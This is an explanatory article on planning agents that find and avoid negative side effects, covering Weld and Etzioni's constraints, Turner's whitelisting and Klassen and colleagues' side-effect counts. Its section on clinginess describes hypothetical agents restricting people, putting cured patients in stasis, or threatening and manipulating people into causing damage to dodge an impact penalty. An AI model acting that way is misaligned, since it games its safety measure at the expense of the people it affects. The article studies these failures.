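# Planning agents that find the side effects of a plan and replan to avoid them

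## What a side effect is and how a planning agent comes to cause one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out, before acting, which actions will lead from the current situation to a goal. A planning agent is such a program together with whatever carries out its actions (a robot, a vehicle, another piece of software). Its plan usually changes more than the goal requires. For example, a robot that fetches a parcel may leave the front door open and scare the cat. These extra changes are side effects. Most are harmless, but some do damage. Over the past decade, researchers in planning and AI safety have built agents that look for the damaging ones, learn from people which changes are unwelcome, and then replan.

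### Plans, policies and features

A planning problem consists of a state-transition system ⟨S, A, δ⟩, an initial state s₀, and a set of goal states. S is the finite set of states the world can be in, A is the finite set of actions, and δ is a function that gives the state resulting from taking an action in a state. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a goal state.

A feature is a variable that describes part of a state, such as whether a door is open. Classical planning, the oldest and simplest form, uses only yes/no features, called fluents, and represents a state as the set of fluents that are true in it. Each action has a list of fluents that must be true beforehand, a list that it makes true and a list that it makes false. It leaves all other fluents unchanged. The goal is also a set of fluents, usually a small one, and the planner may leave any fluent outside that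 set true or false, whichever is convenient.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers mostly use a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states and actions as before, but a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a) gives a number for taking that action in that state. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough because the agent may reach a state it did not expect, so it needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value of a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from s₀ onward. Planning means finding the policy with the highest value, so anything the reward function leaves out has no influence on which policy the agent chooses.

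*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. Suppose it also loses one point for each step, and the detour around the vase takes one extra step. The path through the vase then scores one point more, so a planner that works perfectly will take it. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance.

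Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons for treating side effects as one general problem instead of leaving them to the designer of each task. The first is that side effects are similar across tasks. For example, knocking over furniture is bad for both a painting robot and a cleaning robot. The second is that side effects are probably bad on average, because people have already arranged the world more or less to their liking, so a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper includes no measurements to support them.

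### Side effects and negative side effects

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that the plan causes and the goal does not explicitly prescribe. More exactly, a fluent is a side effect if it is false at the start, true at the end and absent from the goal. A fluent that is true at the start and false at the end also counts.

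Suppose the vase room is described by three fluents: "box on the left", "box on the right" and "vase intact". The goal is "box on the right". The robot pushes the box straight across, and by the definition its plan has two side effects. The vase is no longer intact, and the box is no longer on the left. The second is unobjectionable, since the task was to move the box. The definition is deliberately neutral, so counting side effects is not the same as counting harm.

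It also compares only the first state with the last. A robot that opens a door, walks through and closes it again has caused no side effect in this sense. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) is stricter. In its basic setting, a policy must never pass through a state in which a protected feature differs from its initial value. The stricter reading is the right one if the concern is that a cat might slip out while the door is open.

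A negative side effect is a side effect that the user or someone else affected does not want. Klassen and colleagues describe a home with several people and robots, in which one robot finishes its task and still has the screwdriver. That may suit the robot, which can use the screwdriver for its next job, but everyone else who needs it is worse off. In another of their examples, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where a shorter agent can no longer reach it. The tall robot would miss this problem if it checked only its own future abilities, because it can still reach the object. Amodei and colleagues had made the same point in economic terms, saying that people want to avoid negative externalities, or harms to others, and have no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

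Formal models tend to simplify this. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) models the probability of a negative side effect as depending on the agent's actions and the environment. The size of the penalty also depends on θ, a parameter for how much the user tolerates. This makes sense when the agent damages the user's own rug, but less sense when the user's self-driving car splashes a pedestrian, because θ does not include the pedestrian's tolerance.

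### An incomplete objective or an incomplete model

An agent can cause a negative side effect because its objective or its world model (whatever it uses to predict the effects of its actions) is incomplete, and the two problems call for different repairs. If the objective is incomplete, the agent may correctly predict that its plan will break a vase, but neither its goal nor its reward takes the breakage into account. If the world model is incomplete, the agent may wrongly predict that the vase will stay intact.

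An agent with an incomplete objective can run the plan through its own model, list every feature that changes, and compare the list with the goal. It then needs to know only which changes people object to, and it can ask. If the agent's model is incomplete, this check won't find a side effect the model omits, however often the agent repeats it. The agent has to learn about the effect from a person who sees what happened or from its own trial and error, and add it to the model before replanning can help.

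The running example in Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 paper is of this second sort. A robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model contains everything that affects how long this takes, but the designer overlooked what happens when the box goes over a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. In the experiments, however, the robot's state does record the surface type and whether the robot is pushing the box. The robot cannot predict dirt, but it can learn that pushing a box on this type of surface brings a penalty. This is much easier than when the model lacks both the effect and the conditions that trigger it, because without the surface type the robot would have nothing to tie the penalty to.

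Usage in the literature is also split this way, which is somewhat confusing. The same paper defines negative side effects as undesired and *unmodeled* effects, which excludes a robot that foresees it will break a vase and does so anyway. The wider definition is more useful because it includes that robot, which still breaks the vase.

An agent with a sound objective can still cause side effects if its model of the world is poor. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The cars had instructions not to run into obstacles, as their users wanted, but their model did not include the fact that a car can edge forward and startle the birds into moving. The developers later added it.

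Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, think an objective is more likely to be incomplete when a program learns the planning model from data. In the past, the same people usually wrote the model and the goal by hand for one task, and the two fitted together. The model often had no symbol for an object the plan might damage, such as a vase, which hid the problem without solving it. The person who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which fluents it contains, or may misjudge what they refer to, such as how small a thing must be for "small" to apply. They may also not think of the side effect, or may expect the system to use common sense as a human helper would. The paper also lists two failures of the model itself: it may have no vocabulary for the side effect, or its predictions may wrongly rule the side effect out.

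It is harder to write a complete goal for a learned model with thousands of fluents, but such a model can represent side effects that a small handwritten one would miss. This matters because an algorithm can only search for side effects that the model represents. The argument comes from a position paper without experiments, and it depends on the learned model being rich and accurate enough.

### Avoidable or unavoidable, mild or severe

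The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues sorts negative side effects by seven properties, of which avoidability probably matters most to a planner. Their 2022 paper defines a side effect as avoidable in an environment if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. The survey's example of an unavoidable side effect is splashing water when every road to the destination has puddles. Under the formal definition, that splash is unavoidable only if the car cannot slow down. In the 2022 paper's driving simulation, only fast driving splashes, and the car loses one point per fast move and two per slow move, so it can avoid splashing by driving slowly through every puddle and arriving late. A side effect therefore counts as avoidable however much avoiding it worsens performance on the task, and how much performance to give up is a separate decision for the user.

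Side effects range in severity from those people can largely ignore to safety-critical failures. If a self-driving car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals, the failure is safety-critical, and the system has to be redesigned and tested again before redeployment. Splashing pedestrians is bad enough to fix but doesn't justify taking the cars out of service. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many negative side effects fall in this middle range, where an agent could adjust its plans while it stays in service, and most of the methods they review address such effects. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in agents built on language models, grades severity by the scope and reversibility of the harm, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the problem beforehand. It describes its ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated.

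The formal definitions in the 2022 paper distinguish two kinds of side effect. Some, called Markovian, follow at once from a single action in a single state, such as pushing the box onto the rug. Others depend on a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the agent goes through. The survey's example of a car that swerved left and right several times to find its position in the lane, and could startle or panic its driver, seems to be of this second kind, since one small steering correction would probably alarm nobody. Trajectory effects are harder to learn from feedback, because a penalty on any single action attributes the effect to the wrong cause.

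The remaining properties are whether the effect is reversible, how often it occurs, whether it is certain or only probable, whether it stops the agent from finishing its task, and whether the agent can observe it. The survey notes that a robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall without having any information that scratches are unwelcome. Side effects have also occurred outside the lab. In Florida, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. Oregon State University's public repository, *Negative Side Effects*, collects such cases. According to the survey, the experiments have mostly used toy problems.

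### The room with the switch

One of those toy problems is worth knowing in detail. Zhang and colleagues place a robot in the bottom left corner of a grid and give it the task of turning off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. Between the robot and the switch are a clean carpet, three boxes (b1, b2 and b3) and three doors, of which d1 is open while d2 and d3 are closed. The robot can move to any neighbouring cell, diagonals included, and it can open and close doors, move boxes and cross the carpet. Four routes matter, here from fastest to slowest:

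| Route | Path | What it changes on the way |
|---|---|---|
| π1 | Across the carpet | Dirties the carpet |
| π2 | Through d1, moving box b1 aside, then through d2 | Moves b1, opens d2 |
| π3 | Through d1, moving box b2 aside, then through d2 | Moves b2, opens d2 |
| π4 | Through d1, around all the boxes, then through d2 | Opens d2 |

The boxes might contain something fragile. The user knows what is in them, but the robot does not. Box b3 and door d3 are distractions, because no best route touches them, whatever the user permits.

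The robot has a complete model of this room and correctly predicts that the carpet will get dirty, but its objective is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues describe what is missing by sorting the features into three sets. The robot knows it may change the free features, which here are its own location and the switch. It knows it may not change the locked features. All other features are unknown, and at the start these are the carpet, the boxes and the doors. To be safe, the robot treats unknown features as locked. This rules out all four routes, because one crosses the carpet and the other three open d2, so the robot has to ask the user a question before it can take any of them.

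The room example illustrates the process that methods in this field share. The agent proposes a plan, finds the plan's side effects, learns which of them people do not want, changes its constraints or penalties accordingly, and replans. Here it would propose π1, find the dirty carpet, ask about it, and perhaps hear that the carpet must stay clean. With the carpet locked, the best remaining route is π2, which involves the box b1 and the door d2. Neither was involved in π1, so the agent may have to repeat the process. The robot with the rug follows the same steps in a different order. It cannot find the dirt by inspecting its plan, so it first needs feedback on its actions, from a person or from its own exploration. It then learns a penalty from that feedback and uses it to plan.

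## Checking each action against stated prohibitions while the plan is built

Before an agent starts planning, people can tell it what it must not do. The agent then checks each action against these prohibitions just before adding it to the plan, so it can repair or drop a harmful step before the plan is complete. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a planner that works this way. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

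Their main example is a softbot (software robot), a University of Washington program that carries out requests by issuing Unix commands. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, point out that its ability to plan is also the greatest danger. Its planner guarantees that a plan will reach the goal, but many plans may reach the same goal with different side effects. If asked to bring disk use below 90%, the softbot might delete irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. The softbot was already running in 1994, but Etzioni and Weld call the safety method preliminary and unimplemented. They support it with definitions, an algorithm and an analysis of how much computation it needs, but no measurements.

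The planner assumes, as classical planners usually do, that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that the agent can predict every action's effects with certainty. Each action's description must also list everything the action changes. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which would score every possible state, but the agent would then have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan. With prohibitions, it can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule. Prohibitions are less expressive, however, and can't specify that a broken vase is worse than a dirty carpet.

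### dont-disturb and restore

A dont-disturb constraint is a condition C that the agent must never newly violate. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every way of filling in the variables in C:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

The constraint that protects the softbot user's files is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

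where ∨ means "or" and f can be anything. In words, whatever is a file at the start must either remain a file or be on tape.

The agent only has to avoid new violations of C and doesn't have to make C true. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a rule that keeps other people from reading a user's files. If others can already read one of the files when the agent starts, the agent may leave it that way.

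A restore constraint is weaker, because it lets C become false while the agent works but requires C to be true at the end if it was true at the start. Under restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition of a side effect corresponds to dont-disturb, and Klassen and colleagues' looser one to restore.

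Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting files that are not on tape, it must refuse the request. If it can carry out a request only by leaving a file uncompressed, it still carries out the request.

### The violation test and the four repairs

The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks a condition that the plan does not yet achieve and looks for an action that would achieve it. The action's preconditions then become new subgoals.

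Before adding an action, the planner calls the function violation(E, C) for each of the action's effects E and each constraint C. The function returns "false" if E cannot violate C, "true" if E always violates C, and otherwise the condition under which E violates C. For example, if C is "P or Q" and E makes P false, then C fails only if Q is also false, so the function returns "not Q".

If the function returns anything other than "false", the planner has to make one of four repairs:

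- *Disavow.* The effect was already true in the initial state, so the planner can add the action. An agent that creates a temporary file and later deletes it is in this position, because the file did not exist at the start either.
- *Confront.* Some effects occur only under a condition S. The planner adds the action, along with a new subgoal that S must be false when the action runs. If pushing a table would break a glass only when the glass is standing on it, the robot takes the glass off first.
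- *Evade.* The planner takes the condition that the function returned and makes sure it will be false after the action. To do this, it works out what has to be true beforehand and adds that as a subgoal.
- *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and backtracks to find another way to achieve the same subgoal.

Confronting prevents the effect, while evading lets it happen in circumstances where it breaks no rule.

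For the disk-space request, the planner considers `rm paper.tex`, a Unix command that deletes the file. Its effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file. The function compares this effect with the constraint above and returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner can't use the disavow repair, because paper.tex exists in the initial state, or the confront repair, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally.

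The planner can still evade by making sure that paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. Deleting a file writes nothing to tape, so paper.tex has to be there beforehand. The planner adds this as a subgoal and finds a backup command that achieves it. The plan now copies paper.tex to tape before deleting it. If the file was already on tape, the subgoal needs no extra step. If the machine has no tape drive, the planner rejects the `rm` action and looks for another way to free space, such as deleting a file that already has a backup. The agent refuses the user's request only if every alternative fails. In all these cases it replans around a single step and keeps the rest of the plan where it can.

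### What the test costs and what it guarantees

Each call to the function takes O(ec) time, meaning that the time grows at most in proportion to e times c. Here e is the number of literals in the action's effects, and c is the number in the constraint when it is written in conjunctive normal form, as a series of "or" statements joined by "and". A literal states that a fluent is true or that it is false. Deleting paper.tex has one relevant effect and the tape constraint has two literals, so there is very little to compare.

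When the planner has not yet decided what an action will apply to, as with "delete some file", the test may report a danger that doesn't exist. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss some safe plans. Weld and Etzioni believe that fixing this would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

A fast test also does not guarantee a fast search. Rejecting an action leaves the planner with fewer options to explore, which may speed up the search, but it may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever without finding one.

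Dozens of prohibitions might contradict each other. If the rules require certain conditions to be true over a period of time, no algorithm can check every possible set of rules for contradictions. Weld and Etzioni avoid this problem because a dont-disturb constraint forbids only new violations. An agent that does nothing creates none, so at least one course of action satisfies any set of these constraints. Even dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P), where P ∧ ¬P means "P and not P", is legal, and they interpret it as an instruction to leave P as it is, whether true or false. This works only if the planner protects P and ¬P separately, because the whole sentence is never true and there would be nothing to protect. However, doing nothing may be the only way to satisfy the constraints, in which case the agent can't do what the user asked.

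### Cleaning up in a second phase

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. First, it finds a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, ignoring the restore constraints. Then it applies the same violation test to each action in the plan, this time using the restore constraints. Wherever an action makes something false that was true at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal and tries to extend the plan to achieve it. It tests the clean-up actions too, since wiping a countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

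This can fail because the planner commits to a way of reaching the goal before it deals with the side effects. Suppose that in the room with the switch from the previous section, the only rules are restore constraints on the carpet, the boxes and the doors. Phase one may well choose the fastest route, which crosses the carpet, and phase two then fails if the robot cannot clean carpets. The route around the boxes would have worked, because the robot only had to open door d2 and could have closed it again. The planner could revise its phase-one choices whenever phase two fails, but Weld and Etzioni warn that this might mean searching through every possible way of reaching the goal.

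They say the problem did not arise in the cases they looked at, partly because most actions in software and in kitchens are easy to reverse. They also conjecture that the planner can usually achieve the clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. If both are true, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. That is plausible for compressing files, but much less so for a robot among vases and carpets, where the most important damage can't be undone.

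### Later forms of the same idea

Writing prohibitions into a planning problem is now routine. PDDL3, a version of the standard language for describing such problems, has an "always" operator for conditions that must be true throughout a plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on task planning for robots, uses it to state that no block may be on a fragile block. This is stricter than dont-disturb. If a block starts on a fragile one, no plan can satisfy the "always" rule, whereas a dont-disturb constraint would only stop the robot from adding more blocks.

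A planner that checks one action at a time may also reach a dead end, where no action has broken a rule yet but every way forward will. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, had their planner learn during the search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, so it could abandon them early. In a large-scale experiment, their techniques often did better than discarding only states where the condition was already true.

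*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) drops the assumption that effects are certain. Its planner checks every state that might follow an action and forbids the action if any of those states would break a rule. This is safe but can be very restrictive, since even an unlikely bad outcome rules an action out. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) takes its prohibitions from law. Under its definition, a plan is law-compliant if none of its actions violates the conclusions that follow from the stated laws, whether or not the plan reaches the goal.

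### A list of permitted changes

All these planners can damage anything that nobody thought to protect. *Worrying about the Vase Whitelisting* (Alex Turner, 2018) instead gives the agent a whitelist of changes it may make and penalizes it for every other change. A gap in the whitelist usually causes the agent to miss an opportunity rather than do damage.

The agent divides what it perceives into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is, for example 50% chair, 30% phone and 20% computer. When probability shifts from one class to another, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount shifted, unless that kind of change is on the whitelist. Permission to turn A into B does not include permission to turn B back into A.

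The agent learns the list from examples. A supervisor shows it acceptable changes, for instance on video, and the agent records what each object was before and after. Turner also sketched a version without fixed classes, in which each object is a point in a space that a learning program has constructed so that similar objects lie close together. The whitelist then consists of pairs of start and end points. For a new change from z₁ to z₂, the agent looks for the recorded pair that minimises

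d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)

where d is the ordinary distance between two points. The smaller this sum, the more the new change resembles a permitted one, and the lower the penalty.

Turner tested the class-based version in 100 random grid worlds of at most 5×5 cells, where the agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary agent that learned by trial and error broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost none, but it failed to finish up to about 10 levels when Turner made its perception noisier. The worlds were tiny, and the agent already had suitable classes for everything it might break, so the results show only that the mechanism works when perception is easy.

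A whitelist is also less strict than a dont-disturb constraint, because its penalty is subtracted from the reward and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Turner suggested that an agent could ask a person to add an entry when one missing permission holds up many otherwise good plans. The methods based on asking the user develop this idea much further.

### The objection that the agent will interfere with others

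Turner identified a serious flaw he called clinginess. The penalty applies to any unlisted change the agent observes, whoever caused it, so the agent can lower its penalty by stopping other people from changing things. In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase Whitelisting*, a commenter called Abram considered this the most damning of the known failures. He argued that a safeguard should do no harm when added to an AI that already has the right aims, but this one would make such an AI try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. Turner gave the example of an agent that cures people of cancer, then might put them in stasis because healthy people go on to break things.

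Weld and Etzioni had considered doing this deliberately, by letting a constraint name the agents it covers so that a planner could also prevent violations by a particular person or by everyone. They expected users to find this extremely annoying, and noted that an agent that doesn't know other people's goals might tidy away their work. Their basic planner avoids the problem because it tests only the effects of its own actions.

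Turner thought it was not enough to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, because people react to what an agent does. If the agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it, the agent is still penalised for the person's decision, because the vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing.

In a follow-up post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, he proposed that the agent compare two simulations at every step. In the first, it follows its plan through that step and then stops. In the second, it stops one step earlier. The penalty counts only effects that appear in the first simulation but not the second, and that also occur at the same time when the agent carries out the full plan. The last condition avoids penalizing an agent for a broken vase when its plan is to push the vase off a table and catch it, since the vase would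 break only if the agent stopped halfway.

By Turner's account, this penalizes the agent for its own effects but not for those of other people. He explicitly assumes that the agent can predict everyone's behaviour perfectly, which the method requires. The method also creates a new loophole, since the agent can avoid the penalty by threatening or manipulating people into doing the damage. Turner saw this as a trade-off that may be fundamental. An agent penalized for everything that follows from its actions has a reason to restrict people, while a method that ignores what people do is safe only as long as the agent cannot corrupt them.

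A commenter raised another problem with delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it several steps later. A penalty based only on immediate changes would not count the breakage, because by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer prevent it. Turner answered that both simulations should run indefinitely, so that the breakage counts against the step that caused it. This answers the objection in principle, but only if the agent can predict what the belt will do. Choosing what to compare the world with is a general problem for impact penalties.

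### What both kinds of list assume

Someone has to write or teach either list at the right level of detail. A class-based whitelist covers every object of a class, so a kitchen robot that has learned from a cook that eggs may become omelettes would not be penalized for using a neighbour's eggs. Weld and Etzioni's rule about tape backups has the opposite problem, because it protects worthless files as strictly as irreplaceable ones.

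The check also works only if the agent's world model predicts the side effect, and handwritten models often have no symbol for it. If the description of `rm` includes only the disappearance of paper.tex, the violation test cannot detect that a document that imports paper.tex will no longer compile. Turner gives a similar case for whitelisting. An agent that passes a strong magnet over a hard drive receives no penalty, because the drive is still a hard drive afterwards, even though its data is gone.

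## Measuring the side effects of a whole plan and searching for a plan with fewer

A planner doesn't need a list of prohibitions or permitted changes if it counts the side effects of complete plans and searches for the plan with the fewest. Klassen and colleagues built such planners in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. Their planners count one of three things: the fluents that a plan changes, the goals that other agents can no longer reach afterwards, or the goals that other agents can no longer reach in the way they intended. The first count needs only the planning problem. For the other two, someone has to tell the planner what the other agents might want to do.

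All three counts measure how far the state after the plan is from the state before it. Amodei and colleagues had called it very naive to penalize distance from the initial state, because the agent would then resist changes caused by nature or other people. This objection is weaker here, because a classical planner assumes that only its own actions change the world.

### Counting changed fluents

A fluent side effect (FSE) is a side effect as defined earlier, a fluent outside the goal whose value differs between the plan's first and last states. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer FSEs.

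In the room with the box and the vase, pushing the box straight across has two fluent side effects. The detour has only one, because the vase stays intact. Every plan has at least one, because the box has to leave the left side, so the detour is fluent-preserving. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, call a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan that reaches the goal. A necessary side effect adds the same amount to every plan's score, so it doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses.

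The count gives every fluent the same weight, so a broken vase counts the same as a moved chair. A designer can give the vase more weight, but must know about vases in advance, which is also the problem with lists of prohibitions.

Because the count compares only the first and last states, it misses a front door that a robot leaves open while it is out buying groceries. Klassen and McIlraith's remedy is to add up the distance from the initial state after every action:

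d(s₁, s₀) + d(s₂, s₀) + … + d(sₖ, s₀)

where sᵢ is the state after the i-th action and d is the distance. An open door then adds to the total at every step until the robot closes it. They left the computation of such plans to future work, and the 2022 paper also looks only at the final state.

### Counting what other agents can no longer do

Whether a change is bad often depends on whom it affects, so Klassen and colleagues also measure what a plan does to other agents' abilities. Each agent has its own set of actions. The acting agent carries out its plan first, and then some agent, possibly the same one, gets a turn. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates who take turns cooking in a shared kitchen, where each should leave the kitchen usable for whoever cooks next.

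The planner receives a set H of pairs ⟨Ĝ, i⟩, where Ĝ is a goal that agent i might pursue and could have reached from the initial state. A plan has a goal side effect (GSE) on agent i if the agent can no longer reach Ĝ after the plan. The plan's GSE score is

Σ w(Ĝ, i) · 𝟙[agent i cannot reach Ĝ from δ(s₀, π)]

The sum runs over all pairs in H, δ(s₀, π) is the state after plan π, w is a weight, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, the score is the number of lost goals.

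If w is the probability that agent i will act next and want Ĝ, the score is the probability that the plan prevents the next agent from achieving its goal. The weight w can instead represent how important it is to keep Ĝ achievable, even if nobody is likely to pursue it.

An agent may still be able to reach its goal, but only by a different path from the one it had in mind. A policy side effect (PSE) covers this case. Here H contains pairs ⟨Ĝ, ρ⟩, where ρ is the policy by which some agent would pursue Ĝ, and the score is

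Σ w(Ĝ, ρ) · 𝟙[ρ does not lead to Ĝ from δ(s₀, π)]

This matters because the other agent would otherwise have to replan, or might not know that anything has changed. A goal side effect always brings a policy side effect, because no policy can get an agent to a goal it cannot reach. A policy side effect can, however, occur without a goal side effect.

### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

The paper's main example is a small grid called the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to drive to a factory, and it leaves oil in every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, so H contains three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells.

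The table compares three plans, of which the third comes from the preliminary report. All weights are 1.

| Truck's plan | Goals blocked | Intended paths blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the factory and clean nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new path | 1 | 2 |
| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach both the tree and the wood | 1 | 1 |

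To save all three goals, the truck would have to clean four cells. If it cleans only three, the two cleaning plans tie on the goal count, and the last plan does better on the policy count. However, that plan leaves the raccoon with no goal it can achieve, while the other leaves each animal at least one. Both scores sum over all agents, so neither shows when one agent bears the whole loss. A designer who cares about this could give the raccoon's only goal a higher weight.

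### How the count becomes a planning cost

Many existing planners can find the plan with the lowest total action cost, so Klassen and colleagues rewrite the planning problem so that its lowest-cost plan is also the one with the fewest side effects. They adapted a technique that Keyder and Geffner published in 2009 for soft goals, which are goals that a planner may leave unmet with a penalty.

For the fluent count, the rewritten problem works as follows:

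1. The planner uses the agent's ordinary actions, now at no cost, until the original goal is true.
2. It then uses a new action called *end*, which requires the goal to be true. No ordinary action is possible after it.
3. For each fluent f outside the goal, it must use one of two bookkeeping actions. The action ✓f costs nothing and is possible only if f has the same value as at the start. The action ×f costs 1 and is possible only if f has changed.
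4. Both actions record that the planner has dealt with f. The rewritten goal requires such a record for every fluent outside the original goal.

In the vase room, the plan that pushes the box straight across ends with two × actions, one for the box and one for the vase, so it costs 2. The detour ends with × for the box and ✓ for the vase, so it costs 1, and a cost-minimizing planner chooses it. The planner can't use ✓ for a broken vase, so breaking the vase adds 1 to the plan's cost. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2021) prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the minimum cost equals the minimum number of fluent side effects. To speed up the search, they make the planner apply the × and ✓ actions in a fixed order, since the order doesn't affect the result.

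Ordinary actions have zero cost, so the length of the plan doesn't affect the choice. The robot would take a thousand-step detour to avoid changing one trivial fluent. In the slides for their conference talk, Klassen and colleagues list the trade-off between a plan's own cost and its side effects as future work.

The policy count uses the same bookkeeping for each listed policy instead of each fluent, and the × action costs that policy's weight. The planner receives each policy as a plan and has to know whether that plan will still work. It finds out by regression, which means working backwards from the goal through the plan's actions. If φ is the set of fluents that must be true after action a, then the set that must be true before it is

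(φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

Add(a) contains the fluents that a makes true, and Pre(a) contains those it requires. If a makes any part of φ false, it cannot lead to φ. The planner repeats this step to obtain the condition under which the last action alone reaches the goal, then the condition for the last two, and so on. The ✓ action is possible if the goal or any of these conditions is true.

An agent may therefore skip early steps that it no longer needs. Suppose a person plans to open a cupboard and take out a cup, but the robot has left the cupboard open. The person can take the cup, so there is no policy side effect. The preliminary report was stricter and required the whole plan to work from its first action.

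### Why the goal count has to copy the state

For the goal count, the planner isn't given the other agents' plans, so it has to search for one for each listed goal. In the wildlife example, it first drives the truck to the factory. An action called *clone* then saves a copy of every fluent. Next, the planner gives the beaver a turn and searches for moves that take it to the tree. If the beaver gets there, the planner can use the zero-cost ✓ action; otherwise it has to use ×, which adds the goal's weight to the plan's cost.

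Before the planner tests the next goal, an action called *reset* restores the saved copy. Without it, the beaver would start at the tree on its journey to the wood, and the result would depend on the order of the tests. All of this happens inside the planner, and the truck carries out only the actions before *clone*.

The preliminary report used a separate copy of the state for each listed goal and updated every copy after each action of the truck. The later version needs only one saved copy. In both versions, every listed goal must be reachable at the start. Otherwise the truck could lower its cost by making an impossible goal possible, which would reward it for helping rather than for leaving things alone. A planner can remove unreachable goals from H beforehand.

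### Results on ten small problems

Klassen and colleagues tested the planners on the wildlife domain and on versions of three standard domains from planning competitions. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint patterns on floor tiles, and no robot can stand on a painted tile. In storage, hoists move crates from containers to depots. Each aircraft, robot and hoist is a separate agent. The researchers chose these domains because the agents can seriously interfere with each other.

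The next table gives the number of side effects, with all weights set to 1. Cells with three numbers list changed fluents, blocked policies and blocked goals, in that order.

| Problem | Policies and goals listed | Ordinary plan | Fluent-preserving plan | Policies blocked by policy-preserving plan | Goals blocked by goal-preserving plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3, 3 | 17, 3, 3 | 13, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
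| zeno-a | 5, 2 | 7, 4, 0 | 5, 4, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| zeno-b | 4, 2 | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| zeno-c | 7, 4 | 5, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| floortile-a | 4, 2 | 6, 4, 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| floortile-b | 4, 2 | 5, 4, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| floortile-c | 8, 4 | 5, 8, 1 | 1, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| storage-a | 6, 2 | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| storage-b | 4, 2 | 8, 4, 0 | 5, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| storage-c | 7, 4 | 14, 3, 2 | 10, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |

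The clearest gain is the reduction in blocked policies. Over the ten problems, the ordinary plans blocked 40 of the 52 listed policies, the fluent-preserving plans blocked 33, and the policy-preserving plans blocked 11. In zeno-c and storage-c, the policy-preserving plans blocked three policies, as many as the ordinary plans, because no plan for those problems blocks fewer.

There is less evidence on goals. In seven of the ten problems, the ordinary plan blocked no goals, so there was nothing to improve. In floortile-c and storage-c, the fluent-preserving plan did as well as the goal-preserving one. Planning for goals instead of fluents helped only in wildlife and floortile-a.

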